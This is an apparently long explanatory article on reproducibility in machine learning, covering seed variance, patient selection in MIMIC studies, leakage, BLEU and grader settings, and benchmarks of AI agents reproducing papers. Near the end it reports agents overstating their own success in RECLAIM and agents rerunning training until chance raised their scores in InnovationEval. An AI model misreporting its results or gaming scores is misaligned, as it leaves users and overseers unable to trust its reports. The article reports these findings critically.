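Almost any seed usually works, whereas a wrong guess at the learning rate can ruin training. Gundersen and colleagues set their own seed whenever they used random numbers, and they reproduced all four papers they found with unspecified seeds, though they could notice this omission only where authors had shared code.

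The original seed would also not help someone who rewrites the method from the text. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, but a new program will use those numbers in a different order or use a different generator. The same seed then produces different starting weights and a different order of photographs.

Some methods fail outright with some seeds. In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) trained LeNet5, a small, well-known image classifier, 16 times with identical settings. Accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 99.0%, and four of the runs ended below 20%. If a quarter of all seeds fail, a reproducer who runs the code once has a 25% chance of being misled, but the chance that three runs all fail is only 0.25³ = 1.6%. The odds can be worse in deep reinforcement learning. Rahtz's finished program succeeded in one of three attempts.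 If that was its true success rate, seven runs would give about a 94% chance of at least one success.

Reproducing a paper without its seed usually takes some extra runs. The missing seed could block reproduction if nearly all seeds fail, or if nobody can afford to train the model a second time.

### Randomness that the seed does not control

Even someone with the authors' code and seed may not get the same model. Pham and colleagues fixed every seed for a larger image classifier and trained it 16 times with the same software and the same model of graphics card. Accuracy still ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%. On pictures of camels alone, it ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. Pham and colleagues describe three causes:

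- Several processes prepare the training data in parallel, and they can finish in a different order each time.
- The software times several ways of doing a calculation and picks the fastest, which may not be the same one in every run.
- Rounding on the graphics card varies from run to run.

Of the 901 people with deep learning experience who answered the team's survey, 83.8% were unaware of such variation or unsure whether it exists.

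Training can amplify a tiny difference between networks. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* reports an experiment that changed one starting weight of a CIFAR-10 network by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three passes through the data, the accuracy of the changed network differed from the original's by more than 10 percentage points. By the end of training, both networks worked and the gap was only 0.12 points, but training had produced two different networks.

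The researchers also trained 100 networks for each source of randomness while holding the others fixed. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 points when only the starting weights varied, 0.25 for data order, 0.22 for the graphics card software and 0.26 when everything varied. Any difference between two runs seems to grow to about the same size during training, so removing one source hardly reduces the variation. Users can't set a seed for the randomness in the graphics card software, but they can switch it off, which slows the software by about 15%.

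Sources of randomness can differ more in reinforcement learning. The rounding test from *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* was one of a series in which a program learned the Atari game Breakout. When the researchers removed every source of randomness, five runs produced identical agents. They then let one source vary at a time, with five runs for each source.

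| What varied | Average final score | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0% |
| Which past experience the agent trained on | 132.8 | 6.7% |
| Rounding on the graphics card | 126.5 | 12.4% |
| Random exploratory actions | 126.9 | 16.9% |
| The game itself, which sometimes repeated the previous action | 29.0 | 37.7% |
| The network's starting weights | 108.6 | 43.6% |

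Five runs per row are too few to rank the sources reliably. The fixed program gave identical results only when rerun on the same machine. On a second machine with a different graphics card, operating system and library versions, it produced a different learning curve.

Sometimes the seed does account for most of the variation. *LODESTAR* (2026), which describes a system for choosing between a language model's answers, reports that retraining with the same seed changed the score by 0.001, while the standard deviation across three different seeds was 0.0054. But the same-seed figure comes from a single repeat.

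### How many runs does it take to tell?

Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as though they came from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some will look different by chance. The experiment therefore shows that five-run averages can differ this much because of seeds alone, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

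Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often statistical tests find a difference between two groups of runs of the same algorithm. They had first got such a false positive themselves, when five runs of DDPG significantly outperformed five other runs of DDPG (p = 0.031). They then took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, the standard Welch's t-test found a nonexistent difference slightly more than 5% of the time, close to its intended error rate. The bootstrap, another common method, did so about 10% of the time. Splits as striking as Henderson's are probably rare.

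Missing a real difference is the more common error with so few runs. Colas and colleagues calculated the risk for two variants of DDPG on HalfCheetah. In a trial with five runs each, the variants averaged 3,523 and 4,905 points, a gap of 1,382, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The uncertainty in a gap between two averages of N runs is its standard error:

standard error = √((s₁² + s₂²) / N)

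With five runs per variant, the standard error of the gap is √((1,341² + 990²) / 5) = 745 points. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a gap of about 1.88 standard errors, or 1,400 points. If the true gap is 1,382 points, just below that threshold, the test will miss it 51% of the time. With ten runs, the standard error falls to 527 points and the required gap to about 920, so the test will miss the difference 19% of the time. When Colas and colleagues trained each variant ten times, they found a significant difference (p = 0.0037).

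Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. The calculation also depends on standard deviations, which five runs estimate poorly. Colas and colleagues show that badly underestimating them can lead someone to choose seven runs when they need 17, and they recommend at least 20 runs for the initial trial.

The stranger's leaf classifier scored 90.9% instead of 91.4%. Suppose that accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, about the same as for the CIFAR-10 network. Two single runs of the same correct program would then differ by at least half a point about one time in six, so the stranger can't conclude much from the gap. If the paper had reported an average over ten runs, and the stranger's ten runs averaged half a point less, the gap would be 4.5 standard errors, and something other than the seed would almost certainly be different. The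 average and spread of several runs would be far more useful to the stranger than the seed.

Many comparisons also have a larger source of uncertainty than the seed. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, studied five tasks involving images, text and proteins, and trained each model 200 times for every source of randomness. Redrawing the examples used for training and testing caused the most variation. Starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as data order. Repeating automatic hyperparameter searches with different random choices caused about as much variation as starting weights.

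A simple formula roughly matched the effect of redrawing the data. If a classifier gets a share p of n test examples right, the random choice of examples gives its score a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 91.4% on 5,000 leaf photographs, that is 0.4 percentage points. For someone who has to photograph new leaves, the photographs therefore add more uncertainty than the seed does.

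Bouthillier and colleagues then simulated comparisons between an old and a new method. One common approach is to run each method once and accept the new one if it wins by a margin typical of published improvements. It accepted about 10% of new methods that were no better and missed about 75% of those that were meaningfully better. A reproducer who trains each method once and sees no clear improvement has therefore learned little about whether the paper was right.

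### When the published score comes from a lucky run

A seed matters more when authors report an unusually good run. If they train ten times and publish the best score, a new run of the same program has a one in eleven chance of beating it, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to be the best. Henderson and colleagues noted that reinforcement learning papers sometimes reported only the top few runs.

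Neural architecture search, in which a program designs the network automatically, has had a similar problem. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, found that nobody could exactly reproduce any of the recent papers they reviewed, because none of those with released code included the seeds. All but two of the papers gave only the performance of the best network found, presumably in a single search. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that researchers sometimes had to run the original code several times to match a published result, which suggests that the result came from a lucky run.

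If a published number came from an unusually good seed, it may be reproducible only with that seed, the original code and a similar machine. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes a CIFAR-10 classifier that averaged 94.42%, while some seeds gave more than 95%. The paper points out that choosing a seed by its test score may only fit the classifier to those test images, without making it better on new ones. Someone who wants a working classifier may therefore lose nothing by getting 94.4%.

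Publishing the seed can even hide the problem. In the Breakout experiment, the fully fixed program scored 146.7 every time, but the average was between 109 and 133 when one source of randomness varied and the game stayed the same. A paper reporting 146.7 would have been repeatable but probably too optimistic. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard's (2022) risky practices include fixing a single seed for "replicability" and comparing methods by varying only the seed. More than half of the 85 language-processing papers Bethard reviewed used seeds in a risky way. The results of Bouthillier and colleagues support the warning against varying only the seed. However many runs they did, varying only the starting weights was never more informative than about two fully independent repetitions of the experiment.

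### Seeds and language models

With language models, chance also affects the score after training. A model usually picks each next word or word fragment at random, favouring the more likely ones, so the same trained model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Many tests of mathematical reasoning are also very short. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, taken from an American mathematics competition, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

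Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each with different seeds. They report standard deviations in scores of 5 to 15 points across three tests, with the largest on the short tests. In their later comparison of more models, with ten runs each, most standard deviations on AIME'24 were between 3 and 9 points. Even this lower range could hide an improvement or create the appearance of one.

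One such case was Open-RS, three small models that other researchers had made by training an existing model further. Their developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs on AIME'24, the original model scored 28.7% and the three new ones scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. None of these gains was statistically significant. DeepScaleR, another model built on the same original, scored 37.0% and kept its advantage. The team had the trained weights of all these models, so it had no difficulty getting them to work.

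Averaging over seeds doesn't remove every difference. Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged over several seeds, and the same model's score on AIME'24 still varied by up to 8 points between five computer clusters. They recommend at least ten runs for tests this small. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that two sets of five runs on AIME'25 may differ, much as Henderson's two groups did.

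Repeating a test takes little compute compared with repeating the training, and there is less evidence on how much training seeds matter for large models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three training runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seed. Their average scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This spread was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the researchers tested. The weakest run left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so part of its lower score may come from formatting rather than reasoning.

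Other large models vary much less. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code using reinforcement learning, with three seeds for each setup. The standard deviation was below 0.5 points for 32-billion-parameter models and about 0.7 to 1 point for 7-billion-parameter models, and the setups ranked the same with every seed. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread in either study. A reproducer who can do only one training run, and whose score is seven points too low, would need to know which of these cases theirs resembles. They could learn this from the scores of a few repeated runs, but not from the original seed.

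## How much depends on data preparation and evaluation code?

A reproducer can use the right algorithm and hyperparameters, average over many seeds, and still fail to match a published score. The score also depends on which examples the authors trained and tested on, and on how a program or people graded the results. In the 22 attempts by Gundersen and colleagues, mismatched datasets and undescribed splits occurred only in failures, but there were just nine such cases. Other studies have measured more directly how much data preparation and evaluation can change a result.

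### Which patients were in the study?

MIMIC is a public database of more than 50,000 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital. Many researchers have used it to train models that predict whether a patient will die. Because these studies use the same records, *Reproducibility in critical care* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2017) could test whether a paper's description is enough for someone else to select the same patients. For 38 experiments from 28 published studies, Johnson and colleagues applied the stated criteria to the database and compared the resulting group with the published one.

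In half of the experiments, the rebuilt group was at least 25% larger or smaller than the original. The table shows four examples. AUROC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the study predicted | Patients, published and rebuilt | Share who died, published and rebuilt | AUROC, published and rebuilt |
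|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, for patients with more than six clinical notes | 10,202 and 21,969 | Not given and 13.5% | 0.81 and 0.88 |
| Death within a year of leaving hospital | 31,244 and 29,572 | 12.1% and 24.6% | 0.85 and 0.91 |
| Death within 30 days of leaving intensive care | 10,066 and 10,696 | 17.0% and 6.4% | 0.88 and 0.85 |
| Death in hospital, for a fixed set of 4,000 patients | 4,000 and 4,000 | 13.9% and 14.4% | 0.82 and 0.85 |

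The first row has the largest gap, 11,767 patients. In the second row, the groups are similar in size, but twice as many patients died in the rebuilt one. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the original team left out patients who died in hospital, a rule that may have seemed too obvious to write down. Their figures support this. In the rebuilt group, 24.63% of patients died, including 12.49% who died in hospital. Subtracting the hospital deaths leaves 12.14%, almost exactly the published 12.06%.

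Johnson and colleagues describe the third group as one of their most faithful reconstructions, and they credit a PhD thesis that set out the criteria in full. The group sizes match well, but the published death rate is nearly three times the reconstructed one, so the two teams must have differed on something else, perhaps which deaths to count.

The 28 studies often left out the minimum length of stay, the age at which a patient counts as an adult, or how to handle patients who returned to intensive care. Other criteria were vague. "Excluded patients missing data" is much harder to apply than a rule requiring at least one heart rate measurement. "Medical intensive care patients" can mean patients in the medical unit or patients treated by the medical service, and some patients stay in one unit while doctors from another service treat them. Only three of the studies had public code that could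 have settled such questions.

Some of the mismatch has other causes. The team used a newer, slightly different version of the database than the older studies did, and it did not ask any authors for help. On the other hand, it had already dropped two studies whose criteria were too complex to apply.

The differences in AUROC are harder to interpret, because Johnson and colleagues did not rebuild the original models. Instead, they trained two standard models on a common set of measurements, without tuning. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, matched or beat the published result in 82% of cases, and the simpler logistic regression did so in 64%. Either the published methods were no better than standard ones, or outcomes in the rebuilt patient groups were easier to predict. In four experiments that used the same fixed set of 4,000 patients, from a 2012 competition, gradient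 boosting came within 0.03 of every published score. In the other experiments, the gap reached 0.19. This suggests that much of the apparent difference between methods may come from differences between groups of patients, though four experiments are too few to prove it.

Later medical papers still leave such gaps. An appendix to *REFORMS*, a set of recommendations for research that uses machine learning, collects reviews of reporting quality. In one review of 152 clinical prediction studies from 2018 and 2019, 69% stated who was eligible, and 29% reported how they handled missing values. Another review of 152 such studies found that 63% reported how they handled missing values, presumably because it applied a looser standard.

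### When the undocumented step is a mistake

If the leaf team's unclear split put the same trees in both the training and test sets, its score is too high. This is an example of leakage. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious link between a model's inputs and the right answers that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or preprocessed the data. The link won't exist in new data, so leakage usually inflates the published score.

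Kapoor and Narayanan examined papers that predict civil wars from facts such as a country's GDP and poverty rate. They found 12 that had tested their predictions on separate data and shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and these were the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression.

One of the leaks came from filling in missing values. Records on poor or unstable countries have many gaps, and researchers often estimate the missing numbers from the rest of the table. One team did this for the training and test data together, so its estimates could carry information from one set to the other. Two later papers reused a filled-in dataset incorrectly. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the error in one of them, the complex model's AUROC advantage over logistic regression shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. In the other three papers, the advantage disappeared.

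Someone who rebuilt that model from the paper and filled in the missing details correctly would have got a much lower score. By the usual standards the reproduction would have failed, even though the mistake was in the original work. Better guesses at the hyperparameters would not have legitimately raised the score to the published one.

Reading the papers would not have exposed any of the four errors, according to the project's website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. Even people who had the code could miss them. *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* notes that other political scientists had already criticized the paper that filled in both sets together, and its code had been revised, but no one had pointed out the leak. When researchers don't release the code, an error can be impossible to trace. *REFORMS* cites a flawed paper on suicidal thoughts whose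 authors had not published the code that selected the model's inputs. Critics who reanalyzed the paper could see that the result was wrong but couldn't locate the exact source of the error.

The website's list had reached 648 affected papers in 30 fields by May 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan compiled it from publications that reported errors, so the count is not an error rate. *REFORMS* cites a review in which 21 of 24 papers on predicting premature birth had leakage. Eleven of the 21 had oversampled, or added extra examples of the rare outcome, before dividing the data into training and test sets, so copies or near-copies of the same case could end up in both.

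### One translation with two scores

Errors and ambiguities can also enter after training, when a program grades the model's output. For machine translation the standard score has long been BLEU, which measures how much of the output also appears in a human translation, called the reference. Let p₁ be the share of the output's words that match the reference, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. Then

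BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for outputs that are too short. If the output has c words and the reference is longer, with r words, BP equals e^(1 − r/c). Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

The formula leaves open what counts as a word. A program has to tokenize both texts first, and may or may not separate punctuation from the word next to it. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) contains an example where this choice matters a great deal. Glosses are written labels for signs, and many of the labels in the example end in an asterisk, such as GERN1\*. The same output and the same reference get two scores:

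| | Asterisks split off | Labels kept whole |
|---|---|---|
| Length of output and reference | 11 and 16 | 7 and 10 |
| Single words that match | 7 of 11 | 4 of 7 |
| Two-word sequences | 5 of 10 | 1 of 6 |
| Three-word sequences | 3 of 9 | 0 of 5, counted as 10% |
| Four-word sequences | 2 of 8 | 0 of 4, counted as 6.25% |
| Length penalty | 0.635 | 0.651 |
| BLEU | 25.61 | 10.18 |

In the left-hand column, three of the seven matching "words" are asterisks. They also form longer matches with their neighbours, which raises the other three shares. The right-hand column has no long matches, so some of its shares are zero. Because a single zero would make the whole score zero, the software replaces the zeros with small values. That replacement rule is another setting a paper might not mention.

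In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) measured how much the choice of tokenizer changes BLEU scores, using one translation system on ordinary text in 12 language directions. For German to English, the system scored 31.2 with a common tokenizer and 33.0 with the official one. This 1.8-point gap was the largest. The average was about 1.0, which Post notes is often more than the improvement a new method reports. Ignoring capital letters added another 1.2 points to the German-to-English score. Readers can't correct for the tokenizer with a fixed adjustment, since the official one raised the score in nine directions and lowered it in three.

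Post then tried to find out which settings seven influential papers had used. The answer was unclear for four, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Even the test set could be ambiguous, because a popular English–German one exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and many researchers didn't know this.

Machine translation researchers largely solved the problem with shared software. Post released sacreBLEU, a program that downloads the reference translations, applies the official tokenization and prints a line listing every setting. *TensorBLEU* (2025) describes sacreBLEU as the gold standard for published scores.

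Researchers mostly score summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a summary written by a person. Grusky's *Rogue Scores* (2023) reviewed more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE and found that most scores were irreproducible because authors routinely omitted the settings. Many had also used software packages with bugs that produce wrong scores. A reproducer with a correct ROUGE program could therefore fail to match a score that was computed with a faulty one.

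### Finding the answer in what a model wrote

A program that grades a language model first has to find the answer in a longer piece of text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of three rules for doing this on one fixed set of outputs. The score ranged from 54.59% to 90.37% depending on the rule. That 36-point spread is far wider than the variation between seeds that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured.

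Evaluators can also choose between legitimate ways of asking the same question. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, they can have the model write out its answer or compare the probabilities it assigns to the options. In the same work, Qwen3-14B scored 75.80% when the prompt contained five solved examples and the program compared the probabilities of the options. It scored 21.10% when the program put the question in a chat format and used only the probabilities of the answer letters at the start of the reply. The second method works only if the model starts its reply with a letter, which it often didn't do in this format.

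Guessing among MMLU's four options would give about 25%, so an evaluator who saw 21.10% would suspect a measurement error. A smaller error is easier to miss. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) describes a grader that looked for an answer in a marked box and used looser rules when there was no box. Neither score would have looked odd, but a model that wrote the box on only 6% of exam questions ranked two places above one that wrote it on 95%, because the program graded it more leniently.

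The exact wording of the prompt can also matter. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports on a cybersecurity test whose instructions contained a literal placeholder to show where the answer should go. Four of the ten models misread the placeholder, and two of those returned mostly empty outputs. All four gave valid answers once the researchers removed the placeholder. *What Broke & Why* (2026) adds two generation settings that can make results misleading. A length limit can cut off the model's reasoning before it reaches an answer, and turning a "thinking" mode on or off can reverse the outcome of a comparison.

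These works mainly describe cases where something went wrong, so typical differences are probably smaller. But someone reproducing a paper without the original prompt and extraction rule can't assume their case is typical.

### When people did the grading

Many language researchers ask people to rate a system's output, because automatic scores like BLEU measure quality only crudely. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) set out to repeat some of these evaluations in several laboratories. They began with 177 papers from two leading venues and excluded 61, including those that needed specialists such as doctors or would have cost more than $2,000 to repeat.

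Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 papers were repeatable from public information. Of the 116, 59 left unclear how many raters there were, and 37 left unclear what kind of people the raters were. So the team wrote to each paper's authors to ask for the outputs the raters had seen, the form they had filled in and other details. It received replies about 45 papers (39%), and for 20 of these the replies contained enough to continue. After several more rounds of questions, the team had full details for experiments from 15 papers, 13% of the 116.

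When authors replied but couldn't help, the most common reason was that they had since left their position, usually as a graduate student, and nobody had kept the files. This may be part of why replies helped less here than they seem to have helped Raff. An author can explain a confusing equation from memory, but can't recall hundreds of outputs and the order in which the raters saw them.

Belz and colleagues then chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five. The flaws in the experiments they prepared included published figures that made systems look better or worse than they were, a failed attempt to shuffle the order of the items, and a method of combining ratings that favoured one rater. Repeating a flawed experiment exactly would have repeated its mistakes, so the team gave up on comparing new results with the published ones. It decided instead to correct and standardize the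 experiments, have each one run twice, and compare the two new runs.

### Checking a number or building a system

A missing evaluation program mostly prevents people from checking a reported score. Someone who rebuilds a paper's translation system without knowing how its BLEU score was computed still has a system that translates. They can choose a tokenizer, score a rival system the same way and find out which is better, but they can't tell whether their 31.2 agrees with the paper's 33.0. The same is true of the ratings that Belz and colleagues couldn't repeat, because losing the raters' instructions doesn't affect the systems being rated.

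Missing data can prevent people from building the system at all. Without access to MIMIC or similar records, nobody could have trained the models in those 28 studies. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) cites Dakota and Kübler's study of text mining, in which a lack of information about the datasets caused 80% of the failed reproductions.

Missing details about data preparation hinder some reproductions more than others. Johnson and colleagues had the database but not the exact criteria for choosing patients. Their simple models still predicted deaths well, but they could not compare their results with the published ones. Rahtz forgot one normalization step, and his agent did not learn properly until he found the omission. Patient criteria mainly determine which patients the score describes, whereas the scale of the inputs affects whether training works at all.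 A reproducer is therefore more likely to get stuck without details about input scaling.

Evaluation code can also affect the model itself. Developers rely on validation scores during training, so a faulty grader can lead them to keep the wrong model. In reinforcement learning for language models, the grading program may also supply the reward. If a reproducer's version marks correct answers as wrong because they are not in a box, the model will learn to put its answers in boxes and may learn little else.

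## How well do AI agents fill in what a paper leaves out?

Rahtz spent a couple of months looking for one forgotten normalization step. An AI agent can read a paper, write the code and run it within hours, and someone with enough computers can have many agents try different guesses at once. Omissions that used to delay a person for months could become quick to work around, provided the agents guess well and notice when a guess is wrong.

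In 2025, AI agents could not reliably fill in what papers left out. The best agent in the original PaperBench tests scored 21.0%, about half of what human experts scored on three of the papers. Later studies show in more detail how results depend on what an agent is given.

### Running, retraining and rebuilding

RECLAIM (Salunkhe et al., September 2026) sorts 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers by what their authors released. For each paper, the team picked the experiment that needs the fewest resources while still supporting the main claim. Four agents tried each paper once. Each agent received the paper, the released artifacts and the target result, but had to work out the experiment's settings itself.

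| What the authors released | Papers | Reproduced by the strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Best rate of any agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 14 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 9 | 27% |
| No code, but the data is public | 33 | 4 | 15% (Muse Spark 1.2) |

Across all four agents, 22% of attempts succeeded when code was available and 10% when it was not. DeepSeek's drop from 14 papers to 4 is unlikely to be due to chance, but its drop from 14 to 9 easily could be.

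A language model then read the records of the attempts and labelled what had gone wrong.

| Main problem | Attempts, out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Ran a faithful experiment, but the number fell outside the tolerance | 76 |
| Rebuilt the method without checking any part against the paper's numbers | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released artifact | 38 |
| Failed before producing any number | 31 |
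| Could not build or install the software | 24 |
| Never launched an experiment | 13 |
| Repeated a number that came with the authors' files | 9 |

The remaining 100 attempts either succeeded or have no label. Unchecked rebuilding was the most common mistake, and 38 of its 63 cases involved papers without code. A careful person rebuilding the leaf classifier would start with the older design and see whether it scores about 91.0%. If it scores 80%, something is wrong with the data or the training, and they would fix that before trying the new design. Similarly, when the successful agents had to rebuild a component, they compared it with a quantity in the paper before spending much computing time.

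The agents rarely ran out of time. The average failed attempt used 29% of its time budget. Papers that needed a lot of compute were hard for the agents, as papers that needed a cluster had been for Raff, but the agents used little of the compute they had. On the 12 papers with the largest budget, 96 hours on an H100, they used 6.2% of the available time and succeeded in one of 48 attempts. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that papers that need more compute also tend to be more complex.

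The agents' reports of their own success were also unreliable. They reported 128 successes, while the automated audit found 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43, but the audit found only 10. DeepSeek underreported, with 19 claimed successes and 27 found by the audit. Anyone who relies on an agent to fill a gap therefore needs a separate way to check whether it succeeded.

AI agents might achieve higher rates than these. Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, and they did not measure the success rate over repeated attempts. Attempts were cheap, averaging $12.21 each, or $66 per confirmed reproduction.

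### Hiding parts of working code

*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) avoided RECLAIM's problem of comparing different papers by using the same papers throughout and varying how much code the agent received. Its test, AutoExperiment, is based on four papers with working code. The team removed between one and five functions (self-contained pieces of a program, here averaging 26 lines). An agent had to write the missing functions, run the experiments and get every result within 5% of what the original code produces. The team also deleted the numerical results from the papers so that agents couldn't copy them.

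Success rates fell sharply when a second function was missing. The last column shows the success rate we would expect if an agent had the same chance of getting each function right and had to get both right.

| Model | One function missing | Two missing | Expected for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
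| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

Kim and colleagues found that most models had negligible success rates once they had five functions to fill in. Much of this decline comes from multiplying probabilities. If an agent fills each gap correctly with probability p, and the gaps are independent, it fills all n of them with probability pⁿ. With five gaps, the chance of success is 0.6% when p is 36.5% and 77% when p is 95%. The steep decline therefore reflects the abilities of the models tested at the time, and a moderately better agent could do far better on papers with several gaps.

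The team also tested GPT-4o without the paper, using only the remaining code. When one function was missing, the success rate barely changed, at 34.1% without the paper and 35.3% with it. The rest of the code often made clear what the missing function had to do. The paper mattered more as more functions were removed, and with four missing, the agent failed completely without it. Removing one function from otherwise complete code is therefore a weak test of whether someone can do without the paper's description.

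Repeated attempts also helped. When GPT-4o made five attempts with one function missing, at least one was correct in 48.2% of cases. This helps only if the user can recognize the correct attempt, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had limited success at identifying which of their own attempts were correct.

AutoExperiment mainly tests whether agents can replace missing code that the paper still describes. Kim and colleagues chose papers whose text matched the code closely and that other people had already reproduced. A detail missing from both the paper and the code would probably be harder to recover. The original code was also public, so the models may have seen it during training. But the agents had at most 30 minutes and $1 per task, far less than a determined person would spend.

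### Pseudocode, prose and a short paper

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, varied the description instead of the code. They used the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to under three, in a series of 21 records. In each of 19 tasks, an agent starts with the program behind one record and tries to match the speed of the next. Its score is the share of the improvement it recovers:

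share recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − new record)

If the old record was 10 minutes, the new one is 8, and the agent gets down to 9.2, it has recovered 0.8 of the 2 minutes gained, or 40%.

The agent received either no hint or any of three descriptions of what changed between the two programs: pseudocode, a prose description, and a "mini-paper" that summarizes the change in the style of a publication. A language model drafted the hints, and the team checked and corrected them. Without a hint, every agent recovered at most 20% on average. The table shows the average share recovered with hints, across the five search strategies the team tried with each model.

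| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 41% | 13% | 19% | 13% |
| Prose | 20% | 7% | 16% | 9% |
| Mini-paper | 16% | 13% | 18% | 18% |
| Pseudocode and prose | 33% | 24% | 19% | 16% |
| All three | 36% | 34% | 20% | 23% |

o3-mini recovered about twice as much when the hint was pseudocode as when it was prose, although both described the same change. Pseudocode is the closest to the code a programmer has to write. A programmer could implement "we even out the brightness" in several ways, but would have almost no choices left to make if given a line of pseudocode that subtracts the average and divides by the spread.

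Raff saw no such advantage, but he had to work with whatever pseudocode the papers printed, while Zhao and colleagues could check theirs against the finished code.

Among the other models, Gemini did about equally well with every hint. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it attempted changes that it couldn't implement and broke a working program. It needed all three descriptions to reach 34%. The mini-paper accurately summarizes the change and is the hint most like a real publication, but no model averaged more than 18% with it alone.

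Errors also accumulated when an agent built on its own work. The team gave o3-mini all three hints and had it start each task from the program it had produced in the previous one. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started the second task from the real record instead, it recovered about 60% of that improvement.

The speedrun shows how different descriptions of the same change affect an agent, but not which detail was decisive, because the team did not delete details one at a time. Some records may also have been in the models' training data. Much stronger models have since replaced all four, and they may need less explicit hints.

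### From the bare question to the whole paper

An agent given no description has to discover the method itself. Epoch AI, a research group, tested this in InnovationEval (summarized in Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agents had to improve on a strong existing way of training a language model. The benchmark for success was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

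GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% once Epoch accounted for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both agents also reran nearly identical training runs until they got better scores by chance, which is the same problem as reporting a lucky seed.

The SDPO paper was probably in the newer models' training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these attempts matched the original result.

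InnovationEval compares agents that don't know the method with agents that remember it or can read about it, but it doesn't test agents on a paper with some details removed. Its results are still relevant to redaction, because an agent that can't match a result even with the full paper may fail with a redacted version for reasons that have little to do with the missing details. An experiment on redaction would need to give the same agent the full paper for comparison. InnovationEval also covers only one technique so far, SDPO, which may be unusually difficult to implement.

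A team including Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 only the research questions of two NeurIPS submissions. According to 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, the agent had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each question. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck on programming errors, but it settled on a hypothesis too early and didn't go back when its method failed. It also left much of its time and computing credit unused, like the agents in RECLAIM. The researchers who wrote the two submissions gave its work overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They were judging the quality of the research, so a low score doesn't only mean that the agent missed their method.

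### Where agents find the missing details

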